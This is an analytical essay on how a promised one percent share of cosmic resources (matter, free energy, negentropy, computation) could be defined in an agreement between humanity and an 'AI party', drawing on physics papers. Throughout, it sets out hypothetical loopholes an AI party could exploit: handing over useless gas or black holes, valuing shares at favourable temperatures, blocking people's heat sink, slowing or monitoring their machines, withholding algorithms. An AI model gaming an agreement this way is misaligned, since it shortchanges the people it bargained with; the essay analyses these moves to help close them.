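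Intergalactic gas, unlike iron, would be a poor building material because it is almost entirely hydrogen and helium. It would be excellent fuel if people could collect it, but it has very little carbon for living things, silicon for computers or metal for spacecraft. People could make those elements by fusion, but they would need metal from someone else to build the reactors.

The AI party could also deliver matter that people can't extract, such as the matter in neutron stars. Lifting a kilogram off a neutron star takes roughly 10 percent of its mass-energy, the same amount it releases when it falls on. That is about 14 times as much energy as the kilogram could provide by fusion if it were pure hydrogen. The owner of a neutron star could get energy by dropping other matter onto it, but not by mining it.

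### Matter inside black holes

Whether or not a black hole's mass counts as ordinary matter, the AI party would have a way to reduce what it delivers.

If matter in black holes counts, the black holes in the inventory would cover about a sixth of humanity's share, since they amount to 0.16 percent of ordinary matter. *The Black Hole Mass Function Across Cosmic Times I* (2021) gives a much higher total. Its model of how stars form and die implies that black holes left by dead stars hold up to about one percent of the ordinary matter in the universe today. If that is right, the AI party could provide nearly the whole share in existing black holes.

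An AI party could also make black holes as a by-product of generating power. *Extracting Energy from Accretion into Kerr Black Hole* describes a cycle in which infalling matter makes a hole spin faster, and the disc around the hole then draws out the energy of that spin. About 43 percent of the matter's mass would leave as energy, and 57 percent would stay in the hole permanently. According to the paper, it is far from clear whether the cycle could work even once. If it did, an AI party that needed to give humanity 5.0 × 10^44 kilograms of black holes could feed in 8.8 × 10^44 kilograms of matter and keep 3.4 × 10^61 joules of energy. Black holes that have lost their spin are still useful to someone with other matter to drop into them, but people would have no such matter if their whole share were black holes.

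If matter inside a black hole doesn't count, humanity's one percent would shrink every time the AI party dropped matter into one. Sandberg and colleagues point out that black holes permanently reduce the supply of ordinary matter, even if a civilization can still extract energy from them. If 99 percent of the region's ordinary matter had gone into black holes before anyone measured the total, humanity's share would have fallen from 5.0 × 10^44 kilograms to 5.0 × 10^42. Star-lifting reduces the AI party's own supply of sunlight along with humanity's, which gives it some reason to hold back, but feeding black holes has no such drawback because they are its best power source.

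Physics doesn't settle which answer is correct. From outside, black holes have only mass, electric charge and spin, "whatever makes them up", as Fabian and Lasenby write. An inspector could measure a black hole's mass but couldn't tell whether it had swallowed hydrogen, iron or dark matter. *Black Holes with Skyrme Hair* considers a single proton, modeled as a skyrmion, a stable knot in a field. As the proton falls in, its electric charge remains measurable from outside, but its contribution to the count of protons and neutrons disappears behind the horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns.

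Many physicists conclude that black holes don't preserve the count of protons and neutrons. *Skyrmion Black Hole Hair* (2016) disputes this. The equations allow some black holes whose swallowed protons and neutrons would measurably affect the field outside, so the count might survive. Even if it does, nobody could build with the matter inside or burn it. The agreement could avoid the question of whether the count survives by fixing the total in kilograms on the day of signing and not allowing shares to be delivered as black holes.

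That would still leave out the energy of their spin, which can be up to 29 percent of a black hole's mass. In principle, someone could extract it without adding new matter. If black holes held one percent of ordinary matter and all spun at the maximum rate, their rotation would store about ten times as much energy as fusing all the hydrogen in stars would release. Most of them probably spin much more slowly. Rotational energy isn't ordinary matter, so the AI party would owe humanity none of it.

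### Dark matter

Promising a share of ordinary matter prevents the AI party from meeting its obligation with dark matter, which astronomers know only from its gravity and nobody knows how to handle. Dark matter makes up 85 percent of the mass in the inventory. If the agreement promised one percent of all matter instead, humanity's share would be 3.3 × 10^45 kilograms, more than the combined mass of all the stars in the region, but the AI party could deliver all of it as dark matter.

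It also means the AI party can keep all the dark matter. People lose nothing by this as long as nobody can use dark matter. In *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, Ćirković and Radujkov expected ordinary matter to be the only usable kind for a civilization that advances soon. In the theory they treat as standard, dark matter consists of particles and antiparticles in about equal numbers, which would release energy if they met. But the particles are thinly scattered and hardly interact with anything, so gathering them would be a huge engineering problem. Sandberg and colleagues think dark matter might serve as fuel one day, though not as material for computers.

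If the AI party solved that problem, it would gain a fuel supply with 5.6 times the mass-energy of all ordinary matter. Humanity's one percent of ordinary matter would then be 0.15 percent of the usable total. An agreement could guard against this by counting dark matter in the total but requiring that humanity's share be provided entirely in ordinary matter. Humanity would then receive 6.6 percent of the ordinary matter. The AI party could reasonably object to giving up that much in exchange for a resource it might never be able to use.

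### A list of grades

Most of these tricks work because the AI party chooses which kilograms to hand over. The agreement could remove that choice by promising one percent of each kind of matter separately, much as contracts for crude oil specify density and sulphur content. The share would then include stars with a combined mass of 14 trillion Suns and planetary material with a combined mass of 6.6 × 10^15 Earths. Each of eight billion people would get about 1,700 Suns' worth of stars and 800,000 Earths' worth of planets. This would be an improvement because it would stop the AI party from handing over the whole share as gas.

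The inventory's rows are too broad for this purpose, though. White dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of stars like the Sun, make up well over one percent of the mass in the row for stars, so the AI party could hand over only white dwarfs as the stars it owed. They are mostly carbon and oxygen, which would yield only about a seventh as much fusion energy as hydrogen. A workable list would have to break its rows down into individual elements and specify how much of the hydrogen must still be unburnt.

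The list would also have to cover the matter's condition and location. A kilogram of hydrogen might be in a tank, in the Sun's core or in the space between galaxies, and the resources needed to use it differ enormously. So the list needs a limit on the resources required for collection, including the energy to lift the matter out of whatever gravity holds it, and a delivery point close enough for people to reach before the expansion of space carries the matter away.

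Someone then has to measure how much of each grade exists. Ayromlou and colleagues report that estimates of the mass in stars range from about 2 to 10 percent of ordinary matter, so the size of a one percent share of the stars could differ fivefold depending on which survey the parties used. Measurements of gas are improving. *Deconstructing the cosmic baryon distribution with fast radio bursts* (Konar, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining the bursts with maps of galaxies to measure how much gas lies in regions of different density. The method recovered the right amounts to within 10 percent in a simulated universe, but it has not yet been tested on real data.

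The hardest part of the list would be the rules for exchange. Neither side would want exactly one percent of everything. People might give up a galaxy's worth of thin gas for a few more planets nearby, and the AI party might agree. But no exchange rate between iron and hydrogen would stay fair as technology changes. People who have only fusion reactors should refuse any amount of iron as a substitute for fuel, but once they can use a black hole for power, they should accept it kilogram for kilogram. The parties could set rates by the useful energy each grade provides or the computing it supports, but then energy or computing would be the real accounting unit, and kilograms would only be a way of delivering it.

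### The full weight

The promised share is initially 5.0 × 10^44 kilograms. If people could drop all of it into the fastest-spinning black holes, they would get 1.9 × 10^61 joules. If the AI party hands over intergalactic gas and people have only fusion reactors, the most they can get from its hydrogen is 2.4 × 10^59 joules, about an eightieth as much. If the AI party has already put 99 percent of the region's matter into black holes and the agreement doesn't count them, that maximum falls to 2.4 × 10^57 joules. If the AI party hands over iron, people with fusion reactors get no energy from it.

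The totals for gas are enormous, but people could collect it only very slowly. The scoop as wide as Earth's orbit, 300 million kilometres across, would gather enough hydrogen to produce about 3.8 × 10^16 watts. That is about 1,900 times the world's present energy use, but only about 1/4,000 of the useful power left in the worst version of the sunlight promise. People would also need material to build the scoop, and their share would contain almost none.

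## A share of free energy or negentropy

Counting useful energy instead of kilograms would settle most of the arguments over grades of matter. It also fits how physicists think about resources, because people use up energy's capacity to do work rather than energy itself. *A Dying Universe* describes the end point that troubled nineteenth-century scientists, a universe at a uniform temperature, where no heat engine can run however much energy is left. Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, point out that entropy rises in every irreversible process, from exploding stars to weather and biology. They write that life can exist because entropy has not yet reached a limit.

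An agreement could promise one percent of this remaining capacity in joules of free energy or bits of negentropy. Calculating either figure requires a choice as well as physics. Free energy depends on the temperature chosen for the heat sink, and negentropy depends on what the matter is allowed to turn into. These choices can change the size of a one percent share by a factor of billions.

### What a civilization spends

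Robin Hanson, an economist, and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued about how to count the resource on a mailing list in June 2014. Hanson held that a civilization's store is fundamentally a store of negentropy. Sandberg (2014), in *for the fermi paradox fans*, asked whether making a bit of negentropy requires kT ln 2 of energy at the current temperature. If it does, energy is the more basic resource, and the amount of negentropy it can produce depends on the temperature of the universe.

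Hanson (2014), in the same thread, replied that energy is conserved, so nobody uses it up. By the definition of temperature, kT ln 2 is the heat that must leave a system for its entropy to fall by one bit. That heat still exists afterwards, and if the process is reversible, no negentropy is lost. The scarce resource is free energy, which he called a form of negentropy, and a careful owner can use it to erase the same number of bits at a wide range of temperatures.

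Sandberg could see how to swap an unwanted bit for a zero in a blank memory, but not how to dump one reversibly into the sky. Hanson answered that erasure is always such a swap. He said any store of negentropy is like a big memory full of zeros, and he counted the cosmic background radiation as one such store. Counting the radiation was the weak step in his argument, since radiation that has left for deep space doesn't come back. In 2019, Hanson, Bennett and colleagues granted that entropy pushed into the uncontrolled background can't be recovered, and based their argument on stores that the civilization controls.

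Sandberg also raised the possibility of using something other than energy, such as spin, to erase information. He calculated that a given amount of mass-energy makes a better store as counter-rotating matter than as matter moving in straight lines, partly because it stays in place. An agreement that promises a share in joules could therefore miss part of the negentropy supply. Particles whose spins all point the same way hold negentropy but may hold hardly any energy, so an AI party that owed only joules could keep all of them.

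### Whose heat sink?

Free energy, F = U − T0·S, depends on T0, the temperature of the sink. Bennett and colleagues calculate how much work a body can do as it comes to the sink's temperature, if its heat capacity C never changes. If the body starts at temperature T, the work is

C × (T − T0 − T0 ln(T/T0)).

The table applies the formula to two lumps that each take one joule to warm by one kelvin. Real metals hold less heat when very cold, which would lower the two large figures but not change the pattern.

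| Work available | Sink at 288 K | Sink at 2.7 K |
|---|---|---|
| Lump at 300 K | 0.24 J | 285 J |
| Lump at 2.7 K | 1,060 J | 0 J |

If the agreement sets T0 at 2.7 K, the temperature of the night sky, the AI party can deliver lukewarm matter and claim credit for nearly all its heat. Recipients whose surroundings are at 288 K, about Earth's average surface temperature, would get less than a thousandth of the credited work. Petela's formula gave a similar result for sunlight and waste heat. Setting T0 at 288 K creates the opposite problem. Matter at 2.7 K would then count as a large store of free energy, because heat flowing into it from warmer surroundings could drive an engine. The AI party could deliver frozen gas, which would be useless to people living under an open sky because the sky is already as cold as the gas.

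The obvious fix is to set T0 to the temperature of the sink that people will actually use, specifying both when and where it is measured. A joule can support more computation as the universe cools, which Sandberg and colleagues take as a reason to wait before using it. Whether or not they are right about waiting, an AI party could value humanity's share at the temperature of a far colder future, hand over very little, and claim that it would be plenty one day.

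### Three values for one Sun

The formula for negentropy, S_max − S, has no T0, but S_max depends on which processes the parties allow, so the unit is less objective than it looks. For a tank of hydrogen, they have to decide whether the hydrogen may burn, fuse or collapse under its own weight before anyone can calculate S_max.

*Gibbons-Hawking Entropy and BMN Strings* (2025) puts the Sun's present entropy at about 10^58, in units of Boltzmann's constant k. All the possible maximums are so much larger that the Sun's negentropy is practically equal to whichever one the agreement picks.

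Suppose first that the Sun may only do what it is already doing, which is to fuse part of its hydrogen and shine. It will release about 1.2 × 10^44 joules this way. Thermal radiation with energy E and temperature T carries an entropy of 4E/3kT in units of k, so if all that energy ends up as radiation at 2.7 K, its entropy is about 4 × 10^66. (Treating it as heat added to radiation already in the sky would give E/kT, a quarter less.)

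If the owner may convert the Sun's entire mass into radiation, the energy is 1.8 × 10^47 joules, and the same formula gives about 6 × 10^69. Nobody knows how to do this, but it wouldn't violate the laws of thermodynamics.

The third possibility is a black hole. A black hole's entropy is proportional to its horizon area, and therefore to the square of its mass. *How greedy is the Universe?* (Izaurieta, Quinzacara and Valdivia, 2026) gives a value of 1.05 × 10^77 k for one solar mass. The Sun is too light to collapse into a black hole by itself, so someone would have to compress it.

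| What the Sun may become | Maximum entropy, in units of k | One percent, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion energy radiated at 2.7 K | 4 × 10^66 | 6 × 10^64 |
| All its mass-energy radiated at 2.7 K | 6 × 10^69 | 9 × 10^67 |
| A black hole | 10^77 | 1.5 × 10^75 |

One percent of the last figure is about 240 million times the whole of the first. Even the last figure isn't an upper limit. Bennett and colleagues cite a final sky temperature of about 2.7 × 10^-30 K, and if the Sun's mass-energy could turn into radiation that cold, the radiation's entropy would be about 6 × 10^99 k.

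A narrow list of permitted changes favours the AI party if it can do more than the list allows. Under the fusion count, humanity's one percent is about 4 × 10^64 k. An AI party that could convert all of the Sun's mass would have 6 × 10^69 k, and humanity's part of that would be seven millionths, the same fraction as under a share of sunlight. A broad list brings everything into the total, but it also lets the AI party provide humanity's share in any of the listed forms, including black holes.

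### An account dominated by black holes

Egan and Lineweaver added up the entropy of everything in the observable universe. Their main improvement was a new survey of supermassive black holes, which sit at the centres of galaxies. The survey included black holes about a hundred times heavier than earlier budgets had assumed. A black hole's entropy is proportional to the square of its mass, so those few account for most of the total.

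| Component | Entropy, in units of k |
|---|---|
| Supermassive black holes | 3.1 × 10^104 |
| Black holes of 2.5 to 15 solar masses | 5.9 × 10^97 |
| Photons | 5.4 × 10^89 |
| Neutrinos left over from the early universe | 5.2 × 10^89 |
| Dark matter | about 2 × 10^88 |
| Gravitational radiation from the early universe | 6.2 × 10^87 |
| Gas in and between galaxies | 7.1 × 10^81 |
| Stars | 9.5 × 10^80 |

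The first figure could be too high or too low by a factor of two, and the one for dark matter by a factor of ten. Later revisions disagree more widely. In *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*, Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024) calculate only 8.6 × 10^101 k for supermassive black holes, although their summary table gives a figure about twenty times higher. The lower figure is hard to believe. They assume that every hole weighs at least ten million Suns, and holds that heavy with so little total entropy could contain at most a sixth of the mass that Izaurieta and colleagues adopt for supermassive black holes in the nearby universe. Izaurieta and colleagues' model implies about 2 × 10^104 k, close to Egan and Lineweaver's result.

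*Cosmological Budget of Entropy from Merging Black Holes* (Chen, Jani and Kephart, 2026) uses gravitational-wave detections to revise the entropy figures for smaller black holes. It estimates 2.8 × 10^98 k for those of 5 to 45 solar masses and 1.8 × 10^99 k for those of 130 to 300, with uncertainties of a factor of ten or more. Supermassive black holes still contribute the most entropy after these revisions.

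This budget covers entropy that already exists, so it measures negentropy that is gone. It matters to an agreement because it shows where entropy can still increase. Izaurieta and colleagues compare two fates for a gas cloud of 100,000 solar masses. If the cloud forms stars, and dust turns all the light they emit over ten billion years into faint infrared, this produces 3.0 × 10^70 k of entropy. If the cloud collapses into one black hole, it produces 1.05 × 10^87 k, or 3.5 × 10^16 times as much.

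Black holes contribute an enormous amount of entropy without being an enormous source of work, because their horizons are so cold. Black holes and stars processed similar amounts of energy in the era when both were most active, but a joule absorbed at temperature T adds 1/T to the entropy. The horizon of a black hole with 100 million solar masses is at 6 × 10^-16 K, whereas the dust that absorbs and re-emits starlight is at about 35 K.

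Egan and Lineweaver count gravitational entropy only for black holes and a thermal background of gravitational radiation because, they note, nobody knows the entropy of a general gravitational field. They separately count the entropy of the cosmic event horizon, the boundary beyond which light emitted now will never reach us. The horizon's entropy is 2.6 × 10^122 k, far more than the entropy of everything inside it. Izaurieta and colleagues estimate that it grows by about 5 × 10^111 k a year simply because space is expanding. If the agreement counted how much the horizon's entropy can still grow as negentropy, the AI party could credit humanity with a share of that growth without delivering anything.

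Even the ceiling for the whole universe depends on which theoretical limit the parties adopt. *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010) applies several published limits to the matter in today's observable universe. Two of them grow without bound as space expands, so one percent of either isn't a definite amount. Another levels off at around 10^123 k.

### Paying in black holes

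Suppose the agreement promises humanity one percent of the Sun's negentropy, including the entropy the Sun would gain by collapsing into a black hole. Humanity's share is then 1.05 × 10^75 k. Because a black hole's entropy is proportional to the square of its mass, a kilogram dropped into a large hole produces far more entropy than a kilogram dropped into a small one. A solar mass falling into a hole of a billion solar masses adds 2.1 × 10^86 k. The AI party could therefore meet its whole obligation without giving up any of the Sun, by placing 10^19 kilograms of hydrogen (about one seven-thousandth of the Moon's mass) beside such a hole and giving humanity the right to drop it in.

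It could also meet its obligation with a black hole merger. Merging two black holes of a billion solar masses each raises entropy by roughly 10^95 k, around 200,000 times the entropy of all the photons in the observable universe. Chen and colleagues stress that such mergers release little energy as gravitational waves compared with the immense entropy they produce. One merger would cover the claim on the Sun about 10^20 times over, but people would get a burst of gravitational waves that they have no means of capturing.

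In principle, humanity could use a black hole's capacity directly by treating it as a heat sink. A commenter on Overcoming Bias' *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson's summary of the 2019 paper, suggested this because the horizon of a supermassive hole is much colder than the sky. Using the full capacity would be very slow, because the entropy would have to be sent in as radiation nearly as cold as the hole, about 6 × 10^-17 K for a billion solar masses. Radiation that cold has wavelengths several times the width of the hole, and light takes five and a half hours to cross that width. If people could send in one bit per crossing, disposing of their 1.5 × 10^75 bits would take about 10^72 years.

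Warmer radiation would go in much faster but waste nearly all the capacity. If people turned their whole 10^19 kilograms into radiation at 2.7 K and sent it in, the radiation would carry about 3 × 10^58 k, and the other 1.05 × 10^75 k would appear on the horizon without anyone having used it. Hanson made a similar point in 2014, writing that the maximum entropy usually comes from huge black holes, which take time to construct and then to "milk".

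Excluding gravitational collapse from S_max would prevent this, but it would also let the AI party keep the benefit of any real use it finds for black holes. A better rule might be to keep black holes in the total but count a delivery only if people can use it to erase bits or do work, with equipment they have, within a stated time. Bennett and colleagues mention in a footnote that a system can have room for more entropy on paper even though no reversible process can put it there. They rightly set such cases aside as irrelevant to their argument about thermodynamics, but an AI party choosing what to hand over would have a strong incentive to look for them.

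### A stock without a rate

Free energy and negentropy are both stocks, so promising people a share of either doesn't specify how fast they may use it. One percent of the energy the Sun will radiate while it burns steadily is 1.2 × 10^42 joules. If the AI party released that energy evenly over 10^30 years, it would supply 38 kilowatts, enough to run 380 human bodies at 100 watts each.

Handing everything over at once can also reduce its value, because hurrying wastes negentropy. Bennett and colleagues explain that running a computation at a finite speed causes something like friction, which produces entropy at each step in inverse proportion to the time the step takes. Errors accumulate at a steady rate, so slower steps collect more of them. If friction produces a/t of entropy per step and errors add bt, where t is the time per step and a and b are constants, the total is lowest at t = √(a/b).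 Running n times faster or slower than this multiplies the entropy per step by (n + 1/n)/2. A deadline that forced people to compute a hundred times too fast would reduce the computation their share could support by about 98 percent.

Even people who are good at preventing errors need free energy to clear the ones that occur. In a later message, Sandberg considered running three copies of a computation and taking a majority vote. This makes a wrong answer much rarer, but the faulty copy still contains just as many scrambled bits, which must be cleared. Keeping stored records and minds intact therefore requires a minimum flow of free energy.

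The agreement could give people the whole store and let them decide how fast to use it. They would then need to guard it and keep it from leaking. Unlike a share of matter, a share of negentropy shrinks even if nobody uses it, because heat seeps from the hot parts of a store to the cold ones. A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected to the 2019 paper that leakage makes perfectly reversible storage impossible. This is true of any real store, though good insulation can slow the loss. The parties therefore have to specify who bears the loss between signing and delivery.

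### Access to a cold sky

An owner of free energy also needs somewhere to put waste heat. Nobody seems to have proposed a separate right to a heat sink, but the need for one follows from Bennett and colleagues' model. If a store can't absorb entropy, erasing information requires sending heat to an outside bath, so whoever controls that bath determines how much the store is worth.

If people received one percent of the Sun's light, used it, and shed the waste heat at 288 K, they would need about 10^22 square metres of radiator facing open sky, or 19 million times the surface area of the Earth. In a sealed habitat containing as much water as Earth's oceans, the same power would heat the water from 288 K to boiling in about two minutes.

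The AI party could make the sky a worse heat sink without blocking all of it. Radiated power rises as the fourth power of temperature, so a small warm patch can send a radiator more heat than the rest of a cold sky. If structures at 288 K covered just one percent of the sky as seen from a bare radiator, they would send it as much heat as a uniform sky at 91 K. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit would then be 34 times what it is at 2.7 K. People could recover much of this loss by using mirrors to shield their radiators from the warm patch, provided the patch stayed put and didn't grow.

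A store that is out of equilibrium offers a partial answer, because it can absorb entropy without using the sky as a heat sink. Bennett and colleagues describe how an engine running between hot and cold parts of the store can power the erasing machine and put the entropy into the cold part. This can continue until the two parts reach the same temperature, whatever is happening outside. An AI party that delivered a store with both hot and cold parts couldn't make it worthless by building a shell around its owners.

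It could still take most of the value. The earlier pair of copper lumps, at 400 K and 200 K, can erase 1.2 × 10^22 bits when used against each other in a sealed room. Under an open sky at 2.7 K, the formula for a body cooling to the temperature of its sink gives 2.2 × 10^25 bits, 1,800 times as many. The gain comes from the cold outside, which a contract for the lumps' own negentropy wouldn't mention.

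A cold store can absorb waste heat in place of the sky, but only until it fills up. Ice could absorb the heat from the world's present energy use, but about two trillion tonnes of it would melt each year. Bennett and colleagues suggest extending a store by trapping some background radiation in an insulated box and using that as a new reservoir. This takes only a little inert matter, but people behind a shell would have no background radiation to trap.

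The same reasoning gives the AI party a motive to claim cold places to dump heat. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a falling sky temperature gives a civilization a reason to take control of as much of the universe as it can, including parts that have already reached equilibrium and look worthless. An agreement that divides only stores of free energy would leave those parts to whoever got there first. To prevent that, the agreement would also have to guarantee people a heat sink, specifying how many watts of heat they may reject, at what temperature, and how much of their sky must stay dark.

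### One percent, delivered

An agreement might promise people one percent of the Sun's negentropy, including what would come from its collapse into a black hole. The AI party could then deliver the full 1.05 × 10^75 k as 10^19 kilograms of hydrogen beside a black hole of a billion solar masses. People with fusion reactors but no means of using the hole could get 6.3 × 10^33 joules from the hydrogen. One percent of the light the Sun will give off would have been 1.2 × 10^42 joules, about 190 million times as much. If they also had to shed their waste heat at 288 K instead of 2.7 K, erasing each bit would take 107 times as much energy, and they could erase about 20 billion times fewer bits than with the sunlight at 2.7 K.

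The hydrogen would still cover the world's present energy use for ten trillion years, if people could get to it. But if the AI party then closed off the sky, people could run their reactors only until their surroundings became too hot to live in.

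## A share of computation

If people's minds ran on computers, a promise of computation would come closer to what they want than a promise of joules. They wouldn't need to care whether their energy came from sunlight, waste heat or hydrogen, as long as their machines kept running. The AI party would have to find the fuel, the building material and the heat sink. People could also check a delivery by timing a program whose answer they already knew. AI companies already make promises in this unit. In 2023, for example, OpenAI pledged to dedicate to safety research 20 percent of the computing power it had secured.

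People who want farms and mountains would have less use for a share of computation. The unit is also ambiguous, because "computation" can mean at least three quantities. It can mean elementary operations (single logical steps such as flipping a bit), bit erasures, or memory (the number of bits a machine can hold). Each has its own physical limit, and an AI party could supply plenty of one and almost none of the others.

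### Energy present and energy spent

Lloyd (2000) calculated in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* how fast a one-kilogram computer could run under the laws of physics. To perform an operation, a physical system must change into a state distinguishable from its previous one. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to do that, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. So it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more logic gates doesn't raise the total, because each gate then runs proportionally slower. One kilogram has a mass-energy of 9.0 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

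This limit depends on the energy the machine holds, whereas the Landauer limit depends on the energy it dissipates. One joule allows up to 6 × 10^33 operations per second for as long as it stays in the machine. At 300 K, one joule dissipated as heat allows up to 3.5 × 10^20 bit erasures in total. The Sun's whole output could power 1.3 × 10^47 erasures per second at that temperature, about 1/4,000 of the operations per second that a single kilogram could perform at Lloyd's limit.

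Suppose the parties estimate the available computation from the Sun's power and the Landauer limit, and then write "operations" in the agreement. Humanity's one percent is 1.3 × 10^45 operations per second. At Lloyd's limit, the AI party could supply that with 2.5 milligrams of matter, about the weight of a mosquito, and keep all the sunlight.

Nobody knows how to build such a machine. It would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would resemble a plasma at about 600 million K. Lloyd calculates that the one-kilogram version would overheat if more than about one operation in 10^10 went wrong. Even at that rate, clearing the errors would take 4.04 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. A 2.5-milligram version would need about 10^21 watts, or about 0.00025 percent of the Sun's light.

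A computer made of ordinary matter would be less extreme. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram could perform about 10^40 operations per second if each atomic nucleus stored one bit and the machine used the normal electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons. At that rate, the promised share would take 130 tonnes.

The agreement could close this gap by measuring both the total and the share in operations. But Lloyd's formula depends only on energy, and nearly all the energy in the solar system is in the mass of its matter. One percent of the possible operations would therefore be one percent of the mass, with all the problems of iron and thin gas. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd also discusses an interpretation in which every particle registers at least one bit and every interaction between particles performs an operation. Under that interpretation a rock computes, so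 the AI party could deliver humanity's operations as rocks instead of computers.

### Room to remember

Memory is limited instead by the machine's maximum entropy in bits. Lloyd's figures for one kilogram show that we can infer little about a machine's memory from its speed.

| One kilogram as | Operations per second | Memory in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation filling one litre | 5.4 × 10^50 | 2.1 × 10^31 |
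| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | about 10^40 | about 10^25 |
| A black hole | 5.4 × 10^50 | 3.8 × 10^16 |

The black hole is as fast as the litre of radiation but has less than a trillionth as much memory, around 4.8 petabytes. It would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after some 10^32 operations. To know whether anyone could program it or read the answer, physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity, which they don't yet have. If an AI party owed only a rate of operations, with no duration or memory specified, it could argue that supplying such a black hole met its obligation in full.

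A promise of memory alone has the opposite weakness, because stored data needs almost no power until somebody uses it. The AI party could provide an enormous archive with a very slow connection. At 10^12 bits per second, reading 10^23 bits once would take about 3,000 years.

### Trading speed for energy

Reversible computers save the most energy when they run slowly. An ordinary chip stores a 1 as electric charge and loses the stored energy as heat when the bit returns to 0. An adiabatic chip raises and lowers its voltages gradually, so less energy turns into heat and the circuit can reuse the rest in the next step.

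In the ideal case, halving a chip's speed halves the heat from each step. The chip also takes half as many steps per second, so it uses a quarter of the power. Hannah Earley, co-founder of the London start-up Vaire Computing, concludes in FirstPrinciples that two such chips do the work of one full-speed chip for half the power. By the same arithmetic, a thousand chips at a thousandth of the speed would together use a thousandth of the power, though at some point the errors that build up during slow steps cancel the savings. Quanta Magazine (2025) adds that cooler chips can sit closer together, which saves space and shortens the time spent moving data between them.

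An owner with plenty of hardware can therefore do a lot of computing with little energy. That makes erasures a poor unit for people whose computers are worse than the AI party's. Suppose the AI party's machines erase one bit per billion operations, while people's machines erase at least one bit per operation. If people received one percent of all erasures, they could perform at most one operation for every 99 billion the AI party performs.

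Reversible hardware is still at an early stage. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test, Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. According to its developers, it is the first physical chip to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on the chip itself. Earley told eeNews Europe that the team deliberately kept the logic simple, using only shift registers and adders, because it had concentrated on the power supply. A second chip is meant to compete on speed and size as well. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes the company's early chips as proofs of concept, not commercial products.

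Superconducting circuits may do better. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes a design that would recycle about 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next. Engineers would also need design tools such as the software in *RENESIS* (2026), which converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible adiabatic ones. According to the same paper, when an adiabatic gate erases information, it loses all the energy stored as charge at that point in the circuit, far more than kT ln 2.

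A memory device announced in October 2026 is estimated to come much closer to the Landauer limit. TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* reports that physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem estimated that a bit stored in a tiny whirlpool of superconducting current at 4.2 K could be operated at about five times the limit. They measured energy losses as the whirlpool moved back and forth, then used simulations to estimate the energy needed to erase a bit. One of the paper's three reviewers opposed publication, arguing that the team had inferred the work done rather than measured it.

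The estimate also leaves out the energy needed for refrigeration. Even a perfect refrigerator releasing its heat at 300 K would raise the total to five times the room-temperature limit, about 1.4 × 10^-20 joules per bit. The device would hardly need a refrigerator under an open sky at 2.7 K, so access to cold sky matters here too.

Commercial chips are much further from the limit. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) takes 10^12 floating-point operations per joule as a reasonable figure for 2026. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts. At that efficiency, each operation uses as much energy as 350 million erasures at the 300 K limit, although one operation involves many bit operations.

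### What the count leaves out

Even with existing chips, the number of operations depends on what counts as an operation. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* lists about 2 × 10^13 operations per joule for Nvidia's B200 chip when it uses eight-bit numbers, and twice that when it uses four-bit numbers. An AI party could therefore double its count by delivering less precise arithmetic. The four-bit figure is also a peak, 40 times the paper's figure for realistic use.

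The speed of a computation also depends on how long signals take to travel. In Lloyd's one-kilogram machine, a bit could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine. If a share were spread over a region as wide as Earth's orbit, a signal would take almost 17 minutes to cross it. A thought that needed a thousand crossings, one after another, would take eleven and a half days, however many operations the machines performed in the meantime.

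Serial speed matters even within one small machine, because some steps can't begin until earlier ones finish. A July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, summarized in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, found that even millions of virtual researchers working on AI could run into limits on how well they can divide their work and put it back together. The AI party would have an incentive to deliver slow machines, since they save energy. If it slowed people's computers a millionfold and supplied a million times as many, the total amount of computation would be unchanged, but a mind running on them would take 114 years to experience one hour.

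Errors can also make a large number of operations worthless. If one step in 100,000 goes wrong, a program of a million steps will finish without an error about once in 22,000 attempts. Running extra copies to catch such errors would also use part of the share.

An agreement also has to say who chooses the programs. Otherwise the AI party might run humanity's operations itself, on projects it considered good for people, and count those operations as delivered. It might also supply machines that blocked some programs or spent most of their time running its own monitoring software. People would need the right to run any program they liked, and the count should include only the operations left for them after overhead such as monitoring.

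### Withheld algorithms

The same number of operations can accomplish far more with better software. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares improving algorithms to enlarging the hardware fleet. An AI party that shared its hardware but kept its best algorithms to itself would, in effect, keep most of the computing power.

Recent estimates put the yearly improvement at severalfold, but they are very uncertain. Most concern training compute, the computation needed to create an AI model with a given level of ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, on one scale of ability. They used families of models built with the same methods to estimate how much extra compute raises ability, and attributed the remaining improvement over time to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a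 given ability falls by a factor of six each year, but their range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold one.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reviews such estimates and gives an estimate of about tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published figures from 3 to 60, and the highest matches the figure in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

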